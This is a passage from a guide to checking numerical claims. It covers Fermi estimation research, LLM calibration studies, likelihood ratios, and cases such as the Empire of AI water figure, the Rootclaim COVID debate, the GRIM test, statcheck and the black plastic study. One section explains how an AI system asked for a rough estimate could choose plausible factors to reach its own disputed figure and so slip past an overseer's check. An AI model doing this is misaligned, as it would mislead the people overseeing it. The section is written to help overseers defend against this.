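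Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions about quantities such as the number of American families or the pounds of tobacco grown in a year. Half the students guessed each answer directly, and the others guessed parts from which it could be calculated. The researchers had chosen these parts without knowing the true answers. They scored each guess by how many times too high or too low it was, so a perfect guess scored 1.

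In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, the split version did worse than the direct version only once, and only slightly. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split ones. The benefit varied widely. Splitting the tobacco question cut the median error from a factor of 103 to 2.1 in one group, but only from 9.0 to 5.7 in another.

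The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in to win a rock concert, and the answer was 66.5 million. Two groups tried it. The median direct guess was wrong by a factor of 831 in the first group and 351 in the second. When students split the question into parts, those factors fell to 148 and 185. The errors were still large because students had to guess how many cards each participant wrote, and few people would guess that it was hundreds.

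The published paper misprinted that answer as 66.5 billion. Other papers cited the figure, and nobody questioned it. If the area had 300,000 high-school students, each would have had to write more than 200,000 cards.

Armstrong told that unflattering story about himself in a later paper. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting an estimate into parts mainly helps with quantities that are both very large and unfamiliar. They recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and randomly assigned them to guess directly or in parts. The study used ten questions, and the table gives the average error as a factor (a geometric mean).

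| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct guess | Split guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
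| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three (the area, the accidents and the wheat). It increased the error for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for large quantities as "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but that figure comes from subtracting one error factor from the other. "Fold" normally refers to a ratio, and dividing the factors gives a typical improvement of three or four times.

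The accident figure looks too good as well. The paper also reports that a quarter of the split guesses were at or below 1.2 million accidents, and another quarter were at or above 63 million. With that spread, the average error cannot have been less than a factor of about 2.7. Splitting still helped a great deal here, since the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million and did not include the true number.

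The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting an estimate into parts can make it worse. One of the parts was the population of the United States, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and their errors were not independent. They had replaced one hard guess with several equally hard ones and multiplied the errors together. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting only when the quantity is very uncertain, probably has at least seven digits, and has parts that are easier to guess than the whole.

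An overseer can avoid some of this by looking up any part that is public knowledge. MacGregor and Armstrong report that Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (*Divide and Conquer?*, 1993) gave participants the US population, and those participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole.

People in the Oregon experiment were overconfident with either method. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. For those who guessed in parts, the figures were 33% expected and 9% actual.

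In all these results, the researchers chose how to split each question into parts. An overseer usually has to do this alone, and the only evidence on how well that works is weak. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students split two questions themselves and gave 11 others a ready-made split. The students who made their own split did worse on both questions, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

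### How well AI systems estimate

A language model can break a Fermi problem into parts and estimate each one within seconds, but in 2021 such models did this very badly. In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (2021), Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues collected 928 Fermi problems from quizzes, websites and student competitions. The models they trained on these problems were off by a factor of 100 on average, only slightly better than giving the same answer every time.

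Their scoring rule gives 1 for an exact answer and subtracts a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error, down to zero. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, used it to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, which scored between 0.40 and 0.50. A score of 0.50 corresponds to a typical miss of one and a half orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30. Errors in the answer key may explain some of that miss, since Kalyan and colleagues warn that the facts and estimates behind their solutions are not always accurate. All three models are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

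An overseer also needs to know how far to trust the range a model gives around its answer. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this with Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. They asked small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for ranges that should contain the answer 99% of the time, but the ranges contained it about 65% of the time.

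GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer about equally often whatever level of confidence the researchers requested: 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The model seems to have given much the same range each time.

Widening the model's ranges afterward can correct this kind of overconfidence. Epstein and colleagues took questions with known answers, measured how far the answers fell outside the model's ranges, and chose a margin that would have brought 99% of them inside. When they added that margin to the ranges for new questions, close to 99% of the answers fell inside. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones.

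The correction can be large. If a model's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, ranges that contain the answer 65% of the time must be about 2.8 times as wide on that scale to contain it 99% of the time. A range that extends a factor of 3 either side of the estimate would need to extend a factor of about 20.

Newer models still tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) tested commercial models on a variety of tasks, not Fermi problems in particular, and found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were underconfident on the easiest tasks and most overconfident on hard ones, which are mostly what an overseer will want help with.

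### Asking the source for the estimate

A Fermi estimate loses most of its value as a check if the overseer gets it from the AI system whose claim is in doubt, because the estimate is then not independent of the claim. Asking that system may still be the quickest way to get an estimate.

Suppose an overseer asks a system for a rough estimate to test its claim that Carlson had 20 million viewers. Its answer might be that 25% of 300 million Americans regularly watch the news, 45% of those watch Fox, and 60% of those watch Carlson, which makes about 20 million. If its claim had been 3 million, it could have given 6%, 35% and 50% for the same three percentages. All these percentages are within the range that the camp teacher thought reasonable. With five factors, each uncertain by a factor of 3, a source can move the total up or down by a factor of 243 without stating any number that looks wrong.

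This can happen even when the source is honest. A person or system that has already given an answer may lean towards guesses that fit it. The overseer then learns little more than they would by asking "Are you sure?"

Asking a different system is safer, in a new conversation that doesn't mention the claim, although different systems can share the same errors. The overseer can also take only the list of factors from the source and find the numbers elsewhere. This gives the overseer the same help that the Wharton students got from a ready-made breakdown, but the source still decides which factors to include, so the overseer should ask what is missing before filling in any numbers.

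Overseers who make the estimate themselves have the same freedom to reach the answer they expect. They can limit this freedom by writing down their factors and ranges before they see the source's number.

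## Using a rough estimate to judge rival numbers

People can use a rough estimate in place of a number they don't have, or to test one that someone else has stated. Testing takes much less accuracy. The students who guessed that their summer camp cost $50,000 to $150,000 could have rejected a bill for $17 million, even though their guess was too rough for drawing up a budget.

An overseer can also test a claim by choosing every input to favour it. If a source says that 200 million Americans watch Tucker Carlson, the overseer can multiply the camp teacher's highest values for each factor. The result is 40.5 million, so the claim is too high even on generous assumptions, and nobody has to argue about the middle values. But the same test would not rule out a claim of 30 million, which is ten times the true figure.

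When two sources give different numbers, a test like this is enough to choose between them only if it rules one out. Often it rules out neither, and the overseer has to work out how strongly the estimate favours the number closer to it.

### How far apart the rivals must be

Let m be the base-10 logarithm of the overseer's estimate, and let a and b be the base-10 logarithms of the two claims. Suppose the logarithms of such estimates follow a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true value, with standard deviation σ.

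1. If claim a is true, the probability of an estimate close to m is proportional to exp{−(m − a)² / 2σ²}.
2. If claim b is true, it is proportional to exp{−(m − b)² / 2σ²}, with the same constant in front.
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels the constant and gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio for a = exp{[(m − b)² − (m − a)²] / 2σ²}

The exponent also equals (a − b) × (m − midpoint) / σ², where the midpoint is (a + b) / 2. The estimate therefore favours whichever claim is closer to it. An estimate at the midpoint favours neither, however far apart the claims are.

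With σ = 0.5, about two-thirds of estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. Suppose the estimate agrees exactly with claim a. If claim b is twice as large, the ratio is only about 1.2, which barely helps in choosing between them. If b is ten times as large, the ratio is about 7. A tenfold error, like the one in a 2024 study of black plastic kitchen utensils, is therefore near the smallest that an estimate this rough can detect.

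An estimate can usually separate two claims only if they differ by more than the estimate's own error. That error is easy to underestimate, and doing so greatly inflates the ratio because the formula divides by the square of σ. If an overseer believes that σ is 0.25 when it is really 0.5, the ratio for claims a factor of ten apart comes out at about 3,000 instead of 7. In the Oregon experiment, people who split the question about the world's wheat harvest into parts were wrong by a factor of 6.9 on average. If their errors follow a bell curve, σ is about 1.05, and the ratio for claims a factor of ten apart is only 1.6.

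A reasonable estimate can favour the wrong source, as in the example of Carlson's audience. The teacher estimated 9.5 million viewers and was 90% confident of being within a factor of 2.66, which makes σ about 0.26. Suppose one source had said 3 million, which was about right, and another had said 20 million. The teacher's estimate would have favoured 20 million by a ratio of 3, because it was above the midpoint of the two figures on a logarithmic scale, about 7.7 million.

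### The chance that the whole estimate is wrong

When claims are very far apart, the formula gives enormous ratios that nobody should believe, because a bell curve around the estimate makes no allowance for blunders. Like Kelvin, an overseer may have based the estimate on the wrong formula, or may have misread a unit or misunderstood the question.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the whole model is wrong, in which case the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of six orders of magnitude. This adds 0.05/6, or about 0.0083, to the probability density under either claim. When the estimate agrees with claim a and σ is 0.5, the density under claim a is about 0.77. The density under claim b is always at least 0.0083, so the ratio is at most 0.77/0.0083, or about 92.

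| How far apart the claims are | Chance that the estimate is nearer the wrong claim, if the model is right | Likelihood ratio when the estimate agrees with one claim | The same, with a 5% chance that the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 38% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Factor of 10 | 16% | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Factor of 100 | 2.3% | 2,981 | 89 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 0.1% | 66 million | 92 |

Refining the inputs barely helps once the claims are this far apart. Halving σ only doubles the ceiling, to about 180, while reducing the chance of a wrong model from 5% to 1% raises it to about 475. An overseer who wants strong evidence should therefore spend the time on a second estimate by a different route.

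The allowance also matters when the estimate is far from both claims. Suppose the overseer estimates 1 million, and the sources say 1 billion and 100 billion. The simple formula favours 1 billion by a ratio of about 80 trillion, because that claim is closer to the estimate. But an estimate at least a thousand times smaller than either claim is much more likely to come from a blunder than from ordinary error. With the 5% allowance, the ratio is almost exactly 1, and the overseer should find out what went wrong.

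Kelvin would have benefited from allowing for a wrong model. If his range of 20 to 400 million years is read as a 90% range, his estimate of 98 million favours an age of 100 million years over the correct 4.5 billion by about 7,000 to 1. Allowing a 5% chance that his model was wrong reduces the ratio to roughly 110 to 1. He would still have backed the wrong age, but Perry would have needed much less evidence to overturn it.

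### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

The journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* describes a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality near Santiago in Chile. According to the book, the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire Cerrillos population of about 88,000. Six months after the book was published, Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, pointed out that this could not be right. He told WIRED that he was no expert, "just some guy" interested in how the media covered the subject.

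Hao compared two numbers. According to Google's environmental report, the data centre could use 169 litres of water a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. A document from the local water service put the residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946 litres. The data centre's yearly figure is 1,045 times the residents' figure.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, tested the second number with two divisions:

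1. Divide 5,097,946 litres by 365 days. The whole municipality used about 13,967 litres a day.
2. Divide that by 88,000 residents. Each of them used 0.16 litres a day, which Masley rounds to 0.2.

That is less than a glass of water. Adults need two to four litres a day to stay alive, and Masley says the average Chilean uses 180 litres of piped water a day. He suspected that the low figure was really in cubic metres (1,000 litres each), which would make it about 159 litres per person per day.

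The two readings differ by a factor of 1,000, so even a very crude estimate can distinguish between them. Any remaining doubt is about the estimate's assumptions. For example, the document covered only the residential customers of one water service, so its figure could have been tiny if nearly everyone in Cerrillos got their water elsewhere. According to another public document that Masley found, the system serving Cerrillos and its neighbours supplied 54,148,639 cubic metres in 2019. For about 650,000 people, that is roughly 230 litres each per day, including water for businesses.

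A reader who finds "a thousand times" incredible can check the two numbers separately to see which is wrong. The 0.16 litres per resident is impossible. The 5.3 billion litres for the data centre is high, but only about 40% more than the yearly use of Google's Iowa data centre, which uses more water than any other existing Google data centre.

Hao wrote in a comment under Masley's post that the figures had seemed strange to her too, so she had asked a Chilean colleague to find out whether the water service had confused litres with cubic metres. The service never replied. Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the story corroborated the figures, and she kept them. She had already thought of the right explanation, and she could have confirmed it without a reply by dividing the figures by the population.

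Hao (2025) published a correction in December, after she and her colleague confirmed that the document used the wrong unit. The ratio is 1.045, a thousandth of what she had printed. She accepted the criticism that a sense-check of the document would have prevented the mistake.

### What the water check left open

Masley's own figure was 0.22 times the city's use, not 1.045. He wrote that Hao was "off by a factor of 4500". That number combines a factor-of-1,000 error, which she has corrected, with a remaining disagreement of almost a factor of five.

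The disagreement is about whether to report the most water Google would have been allowed to draw, which is 169 litres a second, or the amount it would probably have used. Masley argues that companies apply for enough to cover the hottest days with every machine running, and normally use far less. He found that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a permit for the same maximum but used about 20% of it. He applied a similar share to Cerrillos and concluded that the data centre would have raised demand on the whole water system by 3%. That equals the use of 19,500 people, or 0.22 times the population of Cerrillos.

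Hao gives two reasons for keeping the maximum. There is no agreed method for discounting the permit of an unbuilt data centre, so any discount would be speculation. Companies can also ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it sought 48% more for three data centres in Aragon, Spain. Her corrected sentence says the data centre "could use" more water than the residents.

A rough estimate can't settle this. If two claims differ by a factor of 4.75, an estimate with a σ of 0.5 orders of magnitude that exactly matched one of them would favour it by only 2.5 to 1. Masley's calculation is about that rough. It relies on one comparison site, and it wrongly converts 3.8 million litres a day into 1.77 billion litres a year instead of 1.39 billion. Dividing 1.39 billion by what the residents of Cerrillos themselves used gives 0.27.

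A better estimate of normal use wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because both figures can be right. The data centre could have had permission to draw 1.045 times what the residents use and normally drawn a fifth of that. WIRED points out that a request for more water than a city's residents use still matters in a country with a long drought. Nobody will measure the actual use, because Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

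Masley also corrected a mistake that a check of magnitude would probably miss. The book said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the study it drew on, that range is for water withdrawn, most of which power plants use briefly and return. The study's figure for water consumed, meaning evaporated, is about a tenth as large. Most readers have no idea whether AI worldwide uses a hundred billion gallons or a trillion, so they could not have rejected either number. Masley found the mistake by reading the next sentence of the study. Hao has since changed "consume" to "use".

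### Do reference numbers help lay readers?

Hao had included the comparison with Cerrillos to put 169 litres a second into lay terms. Researchers call such a restatement a *perspective*. For example, The Marketing Society's *The power of context* restates 300 million firearms in the United States as about one per person.

Perspective sentences seem to help people notice wrong numbers. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016), in *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, collected these sentences from online workers for numbers in news articles, then ran three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants. The sentences made people substantially better at remembering numbers they had read, estimating numbers they had not read, and detecting errors in figures the researchers had altered.

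*To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) compared the areas and populations of countries with those of American states, as in "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas". Participants still understood the numbers better up to six weeks later.

The simplest way to put a large number in perspective is to divide it by the population, as Masley did. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters, Galvani and colleagues) found that this improved people's understanding of large government budgets. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) tested it against more elaborate methods. For a $100 million cut in the American military budget, the simple rule gives about 30 cents per person. Online workers compared the cut to the price of a high-end private jet, and a program that uses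 the surrounding text gave 0.01% of the military budget.

Participants acting as news editors rated the simple rule about as highly as the program, and both above the crowd's suggestions. They rated a mixture of all three highest. But Cao and colleagues measured which sentences people preferred, and people can like a comparison that doesn't help them find a mistake. For example, a military budget cut of thirty cents per person sounds trivial whether it is large or small for that budget, but readers told that it is 0.01% of the budget can see at once that it is small.

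A comparison also has to use something the reader knows about. Most readers don't know how much water a town or a data centre uses, so they can't judge "a thousand times the town's water", and Masley found nobody who had questioned the claim before him. But everyone knows that people drink more than 0.16 litres a day. An overseer should therefore keep converting a number until they can compare it with something they know from experience, and should not let the source choose the comparison.

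Rounding the rival numbers first probably makes them easier to compare with a rough estimate. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* describes experiments in which some readers saw a precise number such as 3,792 and others saw a rounded one such as 4,000. Those who saw rounded numbers were over 20 percentage points more likely to remember something close to the precise value. Rounding 3,792 to 4,000 changes it by about 5%, which makes no difference when the estimate is only accurate to within a factor of three.

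Without help, readers aren't good at finding errors. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman gave 300 people online news articles, some with mathematical errors. Several struggled to recognise the errors, and some thought they had seen errors that weren't there. Readers who noticed or imagined an error thought less of the article and its source. These readers' feeling that the numbers were wrong was poor evidence that they were, so an overseer who suspects an error should do the division before trusting that suspicion.

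Training might help. Ranney, Rinne and colleagues designed a course on numbers and evidence for 55 first-year graduate students of journalism, with 4.5 hours in class and 20 hours of homework. *More Numerate*, SRI International's account of the project, considers the results encouraging for such a short course. But it concludes that students would need a longer one to get better at estimation, particularly at criticising their own first estimates.

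### Multiplying many rough ratios

Each of these cases uses one estimate to judge one number. Some people have tried to settle much larger disputes by assigning a likelihood ratio to every piece of evidence and multiplying the ratios together. This is correct if the pieces are independent and the ratios are right. But the ratios are themselves rough estimates, and multiplying them compounds their errors, as in a Fermi estimate. With twenty ratios, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 136 even if the errors are independent.

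The Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that applies this method to disputed questions, and offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. One was that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, took the bet. They chose as judges Will van Treuren, who has a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician who has worked on virology. Each spent about 100 hours on the question, and in 2024 both decided in Miller's favor. The blogger Scott Alexander watched all 15 hours of the debate and described it in *Practically-A-Book Review*.

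Much of the argument was about the fact that many of the first known cases were at a market that sold wild animals. About one in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked there, so Miller gave a leaked virus a one in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market. Wilf replied that a likelihood ratio also needs the chance that a natural outbreak would first appear there, which he put below 3%. At 3%, the ratio in Miller's favour falls from 10,000 to 300. Wilf also argued that a huge, crowded indoor market is much more likely than a random place to produce the first cluster anyone notices, so giving a leaked virus less than a 1% chance of first appearing there was overconfident. With 1% and 3%, the ratio is 3, so whether the market cases are nearly decisive evidence or nearly worthless depends on two guesses.

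Miller also showed a slide in which he multiplied about twenty steps to get a probability of less than one in 10²⁵ for a laboratory origin. Alexander objects that the steps were not independent. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that scientists would give the virus one odd genetic feature, and a one in twenty chance that they would add a second. Multiplying these gives one in 200. But scientists who chose one odd feature may be studying odd features. If half of them would add the second, the chance of both is one in 20. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander later wrote that Miller had convinced him that the most extreme odds were entirely trolling, and apologised for presenting them otherwise.

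The proper remedy is to estimate each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The economist Andrew Levin does this at one point in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19 using Spatiotemporal and Zoonotic Data*, where he uses the odds that the outbreak would occur in Wuhan given that it occurred in China. This avoids counting the same coincidence twice, but each number is still a guess.

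Wilf limited extreme ratios for the same reason that a single estimate has a ceiling. In his example, a prosecutor tells a court that only one innocent person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene. But laboratories mix up samples, and people plant evidence. If these problems produce a match for one innocent suspect in 1,000, the ratio is about 1,000, however rare the DNA is.

This caused trouble because only one side allowed for error. Wilf thought he could have argued that a certain feature of the virus had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he allowed for mistakes in his reasoning and used a ratio of 20. Miller made no such allowance in his ratio of 10,000 for the market. Wilf (2024) complains in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* that when the judges could not decide between the two sides, they ended up with something like an average, which favoured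 whoever had given the more extreme numbers. An overseer who combines ratios from two sources should therefore apply the same allowance for error to both.

There is no safe size for that allowance. Alexander imagines someone who lists 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and, out of modesty, is only 99% sure that each won't happen. Multiplying those probabilities gives about a 37% chance of sunrise. Limiting every ratio to a modest size can mislead as much as leaving them all extreme.

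Miller, Wilf, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer each worked out total odds. Their answers spanned 23 orders of magnitude, or about seven without Miller's. The four who had not debated still differed by a factor of 50. A factor of 16 is enough to turn an 80% chance of one answer into an 80% chance of the other.

Neither judge relied mainly on the multiplication. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before he gave a calculation, and he doubted that calculating was an appropriate method. He included one because it seemed fair to attempt it after criticising Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren reasoned informally and calculated separately, and was relieved when the answers agreed. He was sure that he had made significant mistakes in the calculation, and he thought such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people still use intuition to choose the evidence and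 the numbers. Legibility still helps an overseer see where two people disagree.

In this case, they differed mostly over the market. Wilf himself wrote that a laboratory leak would be the clear winner if the market evidence turned out to be weak. Since the conclusion depends on that evidence, an overseer with an hour to spare would do better to spend it checking the market than filling in twenty ratios. An hour might not be enough, because Weissman (2026) still disputes that the first human infections happened at the market, and cites signs that the virus had already spread fairly widely before any known case linked to it.

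## Checking a document against itself and against public figures

A rough estimate is usually enough to tell two numbers apart only if they differ by a factor of about ten. The numbers in a document often constrain one another much more tightly, so an overseer who compares them can find an error of less than 1%. A consistency check tests whether several statements can all be true at once, but doesn't show which of them are true. Unlike questioning the source further, it requires only the finished document and sometimes a publicly available number for comparison.

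There are three main kinds:

- Redoing the arithmetic. If a document gives both the inputs and the result of a calculation, the overseer can repeat it, as Masley did with the water figures.
- Testing whether a statistic is possible. Some calculations can give only certain results. In a class of 20, for example, 30% or 35% of the pupils can be left-handed, but not 33%.
- Comparing a part with a known total. Five hospitals can't have recorded more deaths than the whole country they are in.

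A document that passes all three tests may still be false, since anyone who invents data carefully or knows the tests can make the numbers fit.

### The GRIM test

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a check on averages of whole numbers. GRIM stands for granularity-related inconsistency of means. In the paper's invented example, 28 students drink Kool-Aid and then rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The reported average is 5.19.

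1. Every answer is a whole number, so the 28 answers must add up to a whole number.
2. Multiply 5.19 by 28. This gives 145.32, so the total should be 145 or 146.
3. Divide 145 by 28. This gives 5.179, which rounds to 5.18.
4. Divide 146 by 28. This gives 5.214, which rounds to 5.21.

No set of answers to this survey can average 5.19. If one source quotes 5.19 and another quotes 5.21, the overseer can reject the first figure without knowing anything about Kool-Aid, even though the two differ by less than half a percent.

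The test gets weaker as the group gets larger. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a wrong average with a random ending has a 72% chance of failing. With 75 people that chance is 25%, and with 100 or more it is zero. Checking several averages from one study can raise the chance of catching an error. If six averages from 75 people are all mistyped, the chance that at least one fails is about 82%.

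Percentages with one decimal place are easier to test, because the test works for groups of up to 1,000. Brown and Heathers leave it to the reader to show that 29.1% of 847 people is impossible. A count of 246 people gives 29.0%, and the next possible count, 247, gives 29.2%.

They looked at 260 recent articles in three leading psychology journals, of which 71 had averages they could test. In 36 of the 71, at least one average seemed impossible, and 16 had several. They then asked for the data behind the 21 worst articles. For nine of these, the authors sent data or checked the figures themselves. All nine contained reporting errors, and two needed extensive correction.

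Many of the errors had ordinary causes. Several authors had dropped participants from the analysis but still counted them in the reported sample size, so only the sample size was wrong. One had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet, which put one group's average into the calculation for the next. The 12 articles whose data were not shared may have been worse than these nine, since earlier research had linked reporting errors with refusing to share data.

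The test gives false alarms when the numbers behind an average aren't whole. A score that averages three questions can include a third of a point, so the overseer has to multiply the number of people by three before testing the average. Brown and Heathers made this mistake with one of the nine articles. Participants who skip a question also cause false alarms, and authors who cut off extra digits instead of rounding can too.

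When an average is impossible, the other numbers may help show what went wrong. In another of their examples, two groups of 44 people average 5.36 and 4.77, and someone mistypes the first as 5.63. The mistyped average fails the test and no longer matches the result of the statistical comparison between the groups, which the software calculated from the correct average, so a typing error is likely. If the result instead fits the impossible average perfectly, someone may have calculated it from an invented number.

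The Kool-Aid study illustrates this kind of cheating. In the story, the researchers added 0.40 to one group's average and subtracted 0.40 from the other's to make the difference look significant. The preprint gives the second group's unaltered average as 4.27, for 27 people. But 115/27 rounds to 4.26 and 116/27 to 4.30, so that figure is impossible too, though presumably nobody meant it to deceive.

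### statcheck and its false alarms

Psychologists usually report a test result with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. A computer can recalculate the p-value from two numbers that normally appear beside it, the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.

The free program statcheck tests whether the p-values in an article match the test statistics and degrees of freedom reported with them. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues ran it on 30,717 articles for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015) and extracted some 258,000 results. Half of the articles with such results had at least one p-value that didn't match. In one in eight, the mismatch changed whether a result was significant. These errors were more common among results reported as significant,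 which could mean that researchers are slower to question a number they like.

The program statcheck allows for rounding. If a paper reports a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05, recalculating the p-value gives 0.055. But the unrounded statistic could be anywhere from 1.95 to 2.05, and 2.05 gives 0.0498, so statcheck does not flag the result.

Statcheck sometimes flags results that are correct. Researchers who run ten tests have ten chances of a fluke, and some correct for this by multiplying each p-value by ten. The corrected value then doesn't match the test statistic, so statcheck flags it. When Nuijten and colleagues compared the program with an earlier hand search of 49 articles, such corrections explained 11 of its 45 flags, leaving aside a disagreement over p-values printed as exactly zero. The program also missed about a third of the results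 that the hand search had found, mostly because they were in tables or an unusual format.

In 2016 a researcher checked individual articles with the program statcheck and posted the reports on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The board of the German Psychological Society objected in its *DGP Letter* (2016), asking people not to use statcheck while its rate of false alarms was unclear. The researcher admitted in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) that statcheck sometimes makes mistakes, and began rescanning the articles with a newer version.

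The two sides then published figures for statcheck that seem to conflict. The developers, in *The validity of the tool statcheck*, put its accuracy between 96.2% and 99.9%. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, reported that only 60.4% of its flags were correct, and that on one of his own papers it raised 14 false alarms and found 4 real errors.

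Statcheck can catch most errors and still raise many false alarms. A reader's comment on Nuijten's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) gives counts of 29 correct flags, 19 false alarms and 5 missed errors. The program caught 29 of 34 errors, or 85.3%, which is the lowest sensitivity that its developers report. But only 29 of its 48 flags, or 60.4%, were correct. Its accuracy, the share of all p-values it classifies correctly, is much higher than either figure because most p-values are right, and each of those it leaves unflagged counts as a success.

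An overseer who sees a flag needs a figure like Schmidt's, which gives the chance that the flag is correct. They can refine that estimate by checking whether the paper mentions a correction. They should also run the program on the rival's paper, because if half of all articles have a mismatch, finding one in the paper by the source they already distrust is weak evidence against that source.

### The black plastic study

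In 2024 researchers from the campaign group Toxic-Free Future and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam reported flame retardants in black plastic household products, some of which contain recycled electronics. They estimated that a person cooking with a contaminated utensil could take in 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day of one retardant, BDE-209. They compared this with a limit based on the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. They gave the limit for a 60-kilogram adult as 42,000 nanograms a day, so the estimated exposure was 83% of that figure.

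But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000. Joe Schwarcz, who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, noticed the missing zero, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Your black plastic kitchen utensils aren’t so toxic after all*. The exposure was only 8% of the correct limit. Anyone who multiplied the two numbers would have found the error, but many people had already read the alarming news stories by the time Schwarcz noticed it.

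The second error was harder to see. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reduced the exposure estimate itself from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day in *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*. They had misinterpreted a formula from a 2018 study of how much retardant moves from utensils into hot cooking oil. The new calculation is 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, where 250,000 is the typical concentration of BDE-209 in contaminated utensils, in nanograms per gram, and 0.117 is the share that moves into the oil.

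Repeating the original multiplication could not have exposed this error, because anyone using the same misread formula would have got the same wrong answer. A rough estimate would hardly have helped, since the figure was only 4.4 times the correct value. To find the error, the overseer would have had to open the 2018 study and understand its formula. Together, the two corrections lower the estimated exposure from 83% of the limit to about 2%.

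Liu and colleagues reply that their core findings stand. They say they set out to learn whether black plastic products contained flame retardants, not whether the exposure was unacceptable. This is a good answer for the chemistry, because no laboratory measurement depended on the limit or the formula. Schwarcz himself agrees that the retardants shouldn't be in these products.

But Liu also told the Los Angeles Times that the first error did not affect the study's recommendations. That is less convincing. Someone deciding whether to discard a spatula needs to know how much retardant they would swallow, and the study's only estimate of that had fallen from near the limit to a small fraction of it. Schwarcz said he wouldn't discard his own utensils on this evidence. This guide calls a claim load-bearing if a conclusion would be overturned were the claim false. The size of the exposure is load-bearing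 for the advice, but not for the finding that the chemicals are there.

### Surgisphere's Australian patients

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 COVID-19 patients on six continents. The study linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths, and the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder, Sapan Desai, co-wrote the study. Neither the company nor the paper named the hospitals.

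Surgisphere's figures for Australia were too high. According to Tsirtsakis (2020), in *Questions over WHO decision to pause global hydroxychloroquine trial*, Surgisphere had recorded 73 deaths at five Australian hospitals by 21 April, while Johns Hopkins University had counted 67 in the whole country. A delay in the public count might explain the six extra deaths, but not why five hospitals would have nearly all the deaths in the country. The statistician Thomas Lumley described a wider gap on the blog StatsChat (2020). The study included 609 hospital patients in Australia up to 14 April, but an epidemiologist had put the national figure at 263 four days earlier.

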